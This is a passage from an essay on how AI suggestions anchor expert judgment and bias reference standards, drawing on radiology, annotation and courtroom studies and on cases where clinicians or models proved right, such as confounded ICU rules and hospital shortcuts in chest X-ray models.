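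Englich, Mussweiler and Strack came close to this with legal professionals. In one study, trial judges averaging more than 15 years of experience read a rape case in which the prosecutor, played by a computer science student, demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. The judges who saw the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, which makes the index about 36 percent, the same as for the wheel of fortune.

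In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the three researchers presented the demand as random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two of the experiments. In one, judges and prosecutors read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, together with a demand for three or nine months on probation. They were told that the number was random, but those who saw nine still gave longer sentences than those who saw three. In the other, junior lawyers produced the number themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Although 79 percent of the participants called the number irrelevant, their sentences moved toward it. Experience made little difference to the bias in this line of research; experienced judges mainly felt more certain of their sentences.

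Anchoring is also hard to prevent. Mussweiler and colleagues cite studies in which neither a prize for accuracy nor an explicit warning reduced it, and one in which it was still detectable a week later. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two attempts to replicate earlier findings that warnings and similar factors change the size of the effect. Neither supported those findings, but the second found anchoring itself to be robust. These replications concern anchoring in general. Direct replications of the courtroom experiments seem to be rare, so the size of the effect among judges is less certain.

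One explanation, which Mussweiler and Strack call selective accessibility, is that comparing something with an anchor brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor. This could easily happen when experts review a list of features. The experts in the rare-disease study connected a rattling breath sound with the immune disorder only after seeing it on the model's list. The link may well be real, but the experts might also have found links to the disorder for many features that the model had ranked highly by mistake.

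### When a language model makes the suggestion

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's suggestions affects the way people label data. They preregistered their hypotheses and collected more than 7,000 annotations from 410 people. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A label counted if at least three people chose it.

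Some people saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 in a plain list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form. The researchers also ran versions with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

A majority of the five people chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81 to 87 percent with them, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. All five chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted.

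The researchers then scored each model against both sets of human labels. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| What was scored | F1 against people who saw no suggestions | F1 against people who saw the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, average of all labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama, average of all labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
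| GPT-4, "health education and support" | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4, "discussion of post-pandemic future" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The models' labels are the same in both columns, so the whole increase, which reaches 0.56 for one label, comes from differences in the people's labels. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. People who saw no suggestions found 4 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's list found 19.

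The suggestions may have improved some labels, since people working without them agreed with one another only poorly to moderately. But there was no independent right answer to compare either set of labels with, and a higher F1 isn't evidence of improvement, because it would also have risen if people had adopted bad suggestions. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, as the experienced judges did, but didn't work any faster.

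The participants were crowdworkers hired online, not experts. Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might anchor less and reject a model's suggestions more confidently, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favor suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested it in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The suggested category was correct for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

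| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped more here than it did in the courtroom, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The two columns cover different mammograms, so if the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the gap overstates the effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the study measured responses to a simulated system, so its figures don't apply directly to clinical practice. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

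Other studies compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable only 23 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so 63 percent of the time with or without AI. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, so AI may influence very experienced readers more than these results suggest.

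A 2026 study from Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, tested whether the timing of an AI's suggestion affects radiologists' judgments. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between rounds. The researchers had secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's suggestions one category up or down. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed these altered suggestions 36.1 percent of the time. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 33.9 percent of the time. Answering first therefore did little to protect them from the AI's errors.

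With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17 or 18 percent. This seems to conflict with Jin, Li and Hamarneh's worry that convincing heatmaps make wrong answers more persuasive. But the researchers had changed the AI's category and presumably not its heatmap, so a mismatch between the two could have revealed the change. A model's own mistake might not produce such a mismatch, because its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation. Familiarity may also have contributed to the drop, since the heatmap round always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the mammograms for the third time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

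The real mistakes of a commercial system had a more complicated effect. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. Among healthy women for whom the AI raised a false alarm, the share the readers cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent when they used AI.

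So the readers followed the AI when it marked nothing, but not when it marked too much. The marks came with suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. The design also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the AI showed them.

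Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. In a randomized trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot assessed some patients before they saw a specialist. To check whether the specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments, the researchers trained a program to tell apart the notes of doctors who had and hadn't received them. It did hardly better than chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about what doctors do when an assessment is wrong, because an assessment they already agreed with wouldn't change their notes.

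### Agreement that rises with AI assistance

If experts see the same suggestion and move toward it, they also move toward one another. Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, studied doctors choosing how much radiation to give cancer patients for the rest of their treatment. Nine doctors judged eight lung cancer patients, and eight judged nine liver cancer patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a dose, saw the AI's recommendation and the predicted chances of tumor control and complications, and chose again. The doctors changed 75 of their 144 decisions.

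Agreement rose in both groups after the doctors saw the AI's recommendation. The ICC for a single doctor, counting differences in overall level as disagreement, went from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver cancer. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few patients. The 95 percent interval for lung cancer was about 0 to 0.43 before and 0.04 to 0.58 after.

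The study can't show whether the decisions also became more accurate, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients at other doses. The researchers instead scored each decision by multiplying the predicted chance of controlling the tumor by the predicted chance of avoiding complications. On this scale from 0 to 1, the changed decisions improved by an average of 0.001 for lung cancer and 0.006 for liver cancer, and the median change for lung cancer was slightly negative. These changes are tiny, though Niraula and colleagues see an overall improvement in them. The software that made the recommendations also made these predictions, for patients in its own training data, and the doctors could see the predictions while choosing. These conditions strongly favored the AI, which makes the lack of a clear gain more informative.

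Agreement can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose two doctors propose radiation doses of 2 and 3 gray per session, and the software recommends 3.6. If each doctor moves halfway toward the recommendation, they choose 2.8 and 3.3, and the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.5. If the best dose was 2.5, their average has gone from exactly right to 0.55 too high.

One doctor never changed a dose for lung cancer after seeing the software's recommendations. The doctor cited clinical trials that had found no benefit from raising the dose and wrote, "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations". The same doctor did change some doses for liver cancer, once from 7 gray to 4 after the software recommended 4.2. This suggests that doctors are harder to anchor when strong outside evidence already supports an answer.

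### When the model helps write its own answer key

Incorporation bias occurs when researchers score a diagnostic test against diagnoses that were based partly on that test. Suppose doctors diagnose heart attacks partly from a blood test, and a researcher then measures the test's accuracy by comparing its results with those diagnoses. The test will look more accurate than it is, because the diagnoses already depend on its results. The same bias occurs if experts look at a model's output while preparing the answers used to score it.

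The standard checklists for diagnostic studies cover this problem. QUADAS, a 2003 checklist for judging study quality, had an item on whether the test formed part of the reference standard. Its successor, QUADAS-2, has one on whether the people who interpreted the reference standard did so without knowing the test's result. STARD 2015, a reporting checklist, requires authors to state whether those people had access to the test's result, and STARD-AI extends it to studies of AI. Because STARD concerns only reporting, a study whose experts saw the model's answers can comply fully by saying so. The score is still biased, but readers can take that into account.

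An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose experts answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time unaided, 95 percent after seeing a right suggestion, and 40 percent after seeing a wrong one. The table compares a good model with a poor one, assuming the unaided experts' errors are unrelated to the models' errors.

| Model's true accuracy | Score against unaided experts | Score against experts who saw its answers |
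|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 91.5% |
| 60% | 56% | 81% |

The unaided experts' mistakes make both models look worse than they are. The experts who saw the models' answers happen to give the good model nearly the right score, but they make the poor one look 21 points better than it is. The true gap between the models is 30 points, but it shrinks to 18 with unaided experts and to 10.5 with experts who saw the answers. Experts might learn to distrust the poor model, which would restore some of the gap, but they would first have to notice its mistakes.

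### Learning or anchoring?

Adopting a model's suggestion can be rational, so a doctor who follows a wrong one isn't necessarily biased. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and a model 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, the model alone is right in 18 percent of cases and the doctor alone in 8 percent, so the model is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69 percent. A doctor who can't tell which of them is right should therefore switch to the model's answer, even though this will sometimes mean giving up a right answer for a wrong one.

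AI support can help experts. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were better at telling the two groups apart with AI than without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were far more likely to decide correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Whether assistance helps overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. In the invented example, experts are right 80 percent of the time alone, 89.5 percent with the good model, and 73 percent with the poor model.

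To separate learning from anchoring, a researcher needs cases whose right answers come from an external criterion, such as a biopsy. For each case, the researcher randomly assigns experts to see a right suggestion, a wrong one or none. This matters because a model's real mistakes tend to fall on hard cases, which experts would also get wrong more often without help. If experts adopt right suggestions much more often than wrong ones, they are using their own knowledge to judge the suggestions. If they adopt both equally often, they are acting like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, whose agreement adds no evidence.

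Even this design doesn't separate anchoring from trust, because an expert might adopt every suggestion after deciding that the system is usually right. Researchers could tell some of the experts that the suggestions are random, as in the courtroom experiments. If those experts' judgments still shift toward the suggestions, trust can't be the reason.

Each of the radiology studies has part of this design. Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions were wrong. The Milan study did too, and it also had unaided readings for comparison. Taib and colleagues used a real system's mistakes, which is more realistic, but the cases with wrong suggestions weren't random. In the Milan study and in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, 30 percent of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. A radiologist who rarely sees a mistake in daily work might be less alert to one.

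Researchers can also ask experts why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents who changed a category after seeing the AI's output gave reasons that were split fairly evenly: they had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, they trusted the AI more than themselves, or they had another or an unclear reason. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Unlike a resident who defers to the AI, one who looks again and sees a lump has learned something about the patient beyond the AI's opinion. But the residents may be wrong about their reasons, as the estate agents were about what had influenced them.

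The difference between learning and anchoring matters less for checking a model than for treating patients. A doctor who sensibly defers to a good model may give better care, but that doctor's agreement still can't show that the model is right. A reference standard has to reveal the model's mistakes, and experts who have seen the model's answer do worst on the cases where it is wrong. In the invented example, unaided experts recognize 80 percent of the model's mistakes, while experts who have seen its answers recognize 40 percent.

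### Recording judgments before showing the model's output

The simplest safeguard is blind elicitation, in which experts record their judgments before they see anything from the model. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues suggest a similar practice for clinics, with radiologists reading the images unaided and documenting their impression first. Researchers scoring a model also have to use that first answer. When the radiologists in Milan answered correctly and then saw a wrong suggestion, they abandoned their answer about a third of the time, so their revised answers would have been a poor reference standard. Researchers can keep the revised answers as a separate measure of how people work with the model.

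For feature rankings, blind elicitation means asking experts which features matter before they see the model's list. If the researcher gives them features to score, these should be in random order, because sorting them by SHAP value would suggest the model's ranking. Sometimes experts have to review the model's list because there are hundreds of features, too many to score from scratch. The researcher can then show some of the experts a version with several features replaced by ones the model ranked low. If the rare-disease experts, who approved 18 of the model's top 20 features, had also approved 17 from an altered list, their approval would have been very weak evidence that the model was right.

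A model can influence experts even if they never see its answers. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo labeled short texts by what they imply about the speaker, such as age or diet. The annotators made their own judgments before anyone considered a model's output, but they followed guidelines that experts had refined with help from GPT-4o, which had summarized patterns in earlier labels. The new labels for male and female speakers closely matched the old ones in Japanese and Italian (kappa above 0.9) but hardly matched them in English and Chinese (kappa below 0.1). Nothing shows that GPT-4o caused this change, since people reviewed and consolidated its suggestions. When Gao and colleagues tested four language models on the new labels, another company's model did best. Still, if a model helps define a category, experts who apply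 the definition faithfully may agree with that model more often.

Daily use could have a stronger effect of the same kind. A radiologist who has read mammograms beside one AI system for five years has seen which shadows it marks and which it doesn't, and may have learned to judge some of them the same way. Hiding the system's output during a test wouldn't undo that learning, so the radiologist could still agree with the system because of it. Researchers don't yet seem to have measured how much this happens. They could compare unaided readings of the same images by radiologists who use a system every day and by similar radiologists who have never used it. If the regular users made more of the system's characteristic mistakes, they would probably have learned them from it.

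Until someone does this, a hospital can reduce the risk by taking its reference answers from experts who don't use the model, or from records made before it started using the model. But its patients and scanners may have changed since those records were made.

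## When experts and models differed, who was right?

Experts who record their judgments before seeing a model's output sometimes contradict it. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) investigated a set of these disagreements to determine who was wrong, and found errors by both the experts and the model.

### Fifteen clinicians and 126 groups of patients

The researchers used the records of 24,508 patients in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. A program called RuleFit built many small decision trees from 17 features, turned the paths through them into rules, and kept 126 that together predicted who would die in the hospital. Each rule defines a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and a low score on a coma scale.

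Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco rated each group's risk of death on a five-point scale, compared with the risk for all the patients. They saw the group's typical measurements but not its death rate. The 126 ratings took each clinician an average of 41 minutes. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the groups by average rating and again by actual death rate, then investigated the groups whose two ranks were furthest apart.

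On the whole, the clinicians judged well. When the researchers divided the groups into fifths by rating, the death rate rose from each fifth to the next. The table covers the 12 groups whose ranks differed most, six in each direction, all by at least 37 places.

| What the groups had in common | Groups | Clinicians' rating, compared with the death rate | Probable source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
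| Very low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | Too high | Miscoded coma score |
| Low coma score, heart rate not raised | 3 | Too high | Unclear, perhaps the same miscoding |
| Old age, other measurements fairly normal | 2 | Too high | Clinicians |
| High blood urea nitrogen, in some cases with high bilirubin | 4 | Too low | Clinicians |
| High blood-oxygen ratio | 2 | Too low | Hidden confounder |

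The coma score measures how well a patient responds, and a low score normally means the patient is gravely ill. Staff can't assess it properly in patients with a breathing tube, who were all recorded in the database with the lowest possible score, as its maintainers confirmed to the researchers. In a later version of the data, 28 percent of the 1,236 patients with a low score and no tube died, compared with 19 percent of the 6,493 patients with a tube. Patients with a tube outnumbered the others five to one, so a low score looked less dangerous in the database than it really is.

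The blood-oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high value is a good sign. More than half of the patients had no recorded value, so the average, 332.6, was filled in for them. Of these patients, 94 percent were not intubated, whereas about 60 percent of those with a real measurement were intubated. A patient with a value a little above the average must therefore have had the ratio measured, and so was likely to be intubated. Among patients with a ratio above about 337, 13 percent of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6 percent of the others. The clinicians had rated these groups as low risk, which was right for the patients who were not intubated.

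Intubation was not among the 17 features, so nobody reading a list of them would have seen it. But the researchers could predict it from the other features with 97 percent accuracy, so a model could use it too.

Comparing feature rankings would have missed this model's fault. The blood-oxygen ratio was the most important feature both for predicting deaths and for predicting the clinicians' ratings, which a study like the one on children with pneumonia would have counted as agreement. But the clinicians used the ratio as a measure of how well the lungs were working, while the model used it largely as a sign of a breathing tube. The researchers found the fault by comparing the clinicians' judgments of specific groups of patients with what happened to those patients.

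The evidence that the clinicians were wrong is stronger for blood urea nitrogen than for age. Urea nitrogen builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, among other causes, and earlier studies of other patients had already found that a high level predicts death. The evidence on age comes only from this hospital. Patients in the disputed groups were about 74 or older, with a median age of 81, and died less often than the clinicians expected. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that the clinicians overestimated the risk of old age by itself. But doctors may send mainly their healthier very old patients to intensive care. If so, the clinicians could have been right about 81-year-olds in general and wrong only about those in the database.

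### What happened without the disputed rules

The researchers then removed rules in stages, starting with the most disputed, and retrained the model each time. They tested it on patients held back from the original data, on the same patients after the maintainers had rebuilt the database, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. Removing rules lowered accuracy on the held-back patients, but removing the most disputed rules raised it on the rebuilt records and the new patients. Keeping only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed best lowered accuracy on those two groups as well.

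The improvement shows that the clinicians knew something an ordinary test could not reveal. The held-back patients' data had the same miscoded coma scores and filled-in oxygen values as the training data, so rules that exploited these faults did well on the test. A developer who relied only on that test would have concluded that the clinicians' ratings were useless.

The fall in accuracy with only the 53 agreed rules matters just as much, because it shows that requiring expert agreement can make a model less accurate. Some disputed rules described real risks that the clinicians had underrated, such as high urea nitrogen, and a developer who deletes every rule that experts doubt will delete these too. Gennatas and colleagues attribute the fall to oversimplifying the model, which is also plausible, since any model may become less accurate if it loses more than half of its rules. Comparing the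 53 agreed rules with 53 picked at random would help to separate the two explanations.

Leaving out the more disputed rules also let the model reach its best performance with about 400 training patients instead of 800. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the model on the same version of the data. So the clinicians' knowledge helped when the data changed between training and testing, and some of that change was in the database's recording methods rather than in medicine. All the patients came from one hospital. The researchers note that a developer needs separate data, ideally from another institution, to decide how many disputed rules to drop.

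A second test gave a much smaller benefit. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, including Gennatas, 2025) used the method to predict when children in intensive care could successfully come off a ventilator. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated 46 rules derived from one unit's data. On patients from a second unit, dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799. Digitale and colleagues describe differences of this size as "unlikely to be clinically meaningful". Dropping 10 or 11 rules produced even smaller gains, which could be due to chance. The clinicians had less to correct this time because the ratings revealed no major fault in the data and the two units belonged to the same health system.

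It is unclear whether the clinicians or the model were right about the most disputed rule in that study. The rule described children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. In the training data, none of them came off the ventilator successfully within the time allowed, but the clinicians ranked the group 43rd out of 46, where 46th was the most likely to succeed. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the 12 hours as a sign that the child already seemed ready. However, the probability of success was 0.2 among later patients in the same unit and 0.4 in the second unit, so the zero in the training data was at least partly due to chance. The model also mostly predicted when clinicians would choose to remove the tube, rather than when a child could manage without it.

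The approach is still in use. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (2026) describes an intensive-care warning system that began with 389 learned rules. The developers used clinical expertise to refine the rules, then retrained the system.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of experts catching a model's error began in the mid-1990s, when an American project tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and revisits its data. One of the original methods produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors would object to this rule because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

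The pattern was in the data. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. For example, suppose that without intensive care, 20 in 100 patients with asthma and 12 in 100 other patients would die, and that intensive care prevents 60 percent of deaths. If 90 percent of the patients with asthma receive it but only 20 percent of the others do, about 9 in 100 patients with asthma die, compared with about 11 in 100 of the others. A model trained on these outcomes would recommend sending patients with asthma home, even though they need hospital care most.

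The project's most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. They could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, but they were more worried about similar errors that they couldn't see.

Their worry seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried, and it showed each feature's effect as a graph. It again scored asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. Doctors could not have objected to the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s,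 because nobody had noticed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that the rule-based method had not produced a rule about it.

Treatment may not fully explain the asthma pattern. Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 people with pneumonia, of whom 139 had asthma. Those with asthma were nine years younger on average and less severely ill when they arrived, and they died at about the same rate as the others. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that those with stable asthma were about a third less likely to die within 28 days than those without asthma, after adjustment for other differences.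 People in the middle of an asthma attack were more likely to die in intensive care, though the size of that effect is very uncertain. So a single yes-or-no feature for asthma combines people at quite different levels of risk, and some of them may have done better for reasons other than intensive care.

The doctors were still right to reject the rule for deciding whom to send home. That decision depends on a patient's risk without hospital care, and the records contained very little about that risk for patients with asthma, because they seldom went without such care. The doctors knew this from their understanding of the disease and of how hospitals treat it, and the death rates alone would not have proved them right.

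### X-rays that give away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real case close to the earlier example of a model that recognizes pneumonia by a mark in the corner of an X-ray. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 percent of the others. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

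The network could score well by recognizing the hospital. Across the two training sites, 91 percent of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80 percent of those without it came from the NIH. A program that used only the hospital's name had an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the images from both sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

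To test whether the hospital was the cause, Zech and colleagues built new training sets that differed only in the share of pneumonia cases from each of the two sites.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUC on new images from these sites | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor, the network appeared more accurate on data from the hospitals where it was trained but performed worse on data from other hospitals. This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers created the confounder themselves and controlled its strength.

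Radiologists might have caught the problem from a heatmap that highlighted the metal token, but they could also have missed it. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions the network examined were each enough to identify the hospital. A heatmap centered on the lungs could therefore have looked sensible while the network was recognizing the scanner. Only afterward, by looking through the images, did the researchers notice that two departments at Mount Sinai used scanners from different manufacturers and that one department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

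COVID-19 made this kind of error even more likely, since developers often took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half their predictive performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image.

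The researchers tested the heatmaps by swapping the side markers between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They also considered other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models showed a drop too, so the network's complexity wasn't the cause. The drop also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so less visible disease in the second set of patients didn't explain it either.

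Removing the obvious clues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that still learned to recognize the source of an image after the researchers cropped it to the lungs and dealt with several other known differences. In these cases, an expert who objected to a visible marker would have been correct, but the objection would have been incomplete. A developer who removed only the marker would have had a model that seemed more plausible but kept much the same fault.

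### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Models have also found things that expert methods missed. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade for osteoarthritis (worn joints). One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Another is that the grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses a source of pain inside the knee.

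In 2021, a group of American researchers trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grade that radiologists gave. They used 25,049 images from 2,877 people and tested the network on 1,295 others. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9 percent, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43 percent, to 6.1 points.

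Patients' own reports answered part of the question, since they don't depend on what radiologists believe matters. But a network might also predict pain by recognizing who the patient is. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily something similar can happen. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the same national collection to build models that predicted, better than chance, whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. Hill and colleagues conclude that it is trivial to build a surprisingly accurate model that makes no sense.

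The pain researchers had checked for several such shortcuts. Their network still predicted pain among people of the same race or income, and they found no sign that it depended on one recruitment site or on image artifacts. When they trained it without any Black patients, it explained much less of the gap than when they used an equally large mixed group. These checks make the result much more credible than the one about beans. Still, the network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain, compared with 10 percent for the radiologists' grade. The grade very probably misses something, but the researchers couldn't say which features of the knee the network was using. It would help to know whether knee surgery relieves pain in patients whose knees the network scores as severe but radiologists grade as mild.

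### The tissue around a breast tumor

Pathologists grade a breast tumor by the appearance of its cancer cells, using a small set of features that has changed little since the 1920s. In 2011, Andrew Beck and colleagues used a computer to measure 6,642 features in tumor images, including some in the stroma, the supporting tissue around the cancer cells. They built a model to predict survival using data from 248 patients in the Netherlands, then tested it on 328 patients from Vancouver.

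The model's score predicted survival in both groups, even after the researchers adjusted for tumor grade and other known factors. Three of its features described the stroma, and these were more strongly associated with survival than the cancer cell features were. The result held on another continent, and the evidence for it is how long patients lived, which no pathologist's opinion could directly influence.

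In a larger study in 2024, Mohamed Amgad and colleagues built a score from similar measurements and tested it on three further groups of patients. It predicted survival better than pathologists' grades did, largely because of features of the stroma and of immune cells. Pathologists' grading had left out useful information, though other researchers had already linked gene activity in the stroma to breast cancer outcomes by 2008. These studies show that the stroma's structure helps to predict survival, but not that it causes some patients to die sooner.

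### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

In a 2022 article, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained a model to predict which emergency patients had a blocked heart artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' choices about whom to test. They found that the doctors made errors in both directions. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and these tests rarely led to useful treatment. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested.

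No test result could show whether the doctors or the model was right about the untested patients. The doctors might have seen something reassuring that wasn't in the records, such as how a patient looked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to these patients next, and found that the high-risk ones went on to have heart attacks and other serious events, including death, at a high rate.

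Even this leaves room for doubt, since a doctor may reasonably leave a very frail patient untested. So the study also compared hospital shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Patients don't choose which shift they arrive on, so the comparison resembles an experiment. The results supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few of the high-risk patients.

They also found that doctors appeared to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms typical of heart attacks, such as chest pain. If researchers had asked these doctors to rank features by importance, chest pain would probably have come near the top, and a model that gave it less weight would have looked faulty even though the lower weight made it more accurate.

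### When a proof decides

In mathematics, a proof can settle a disagreement completely. Computer scientists had long assumed that certain problems have no substantially faster solution than the known ones. For 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, they assumed that the time needed grows roughly with the square of the list's length. For finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, they assumed that it grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it. The practical gain is tiny,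 since the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1 percent of the steps for a list of a million numbers. But the assumptions ruled out any such improvement, so the experts who accepted them were wrong. They had agreed largely because many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, and that kind of evidence can mislead everyone at once. Anyone able to follow the proof could check it, so nobody had to weigh the experts' reputation against the model's.

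### Why the cases give no rate

Experts were right in about half of these cases, but we can't infer from this how often they are right in general, because researchers publish disagreements that turned out to be interesting. They rarely write about an expert who wrongly objects to a model and then withdraws the objection, or about a strange pattern that a developer quietly removes. Showing that a model was right is also harder than showing that it was wrong, because it requires outcomes that experts didn't determine, whereas an error such as a miscoded column is obvious once someone has found it.

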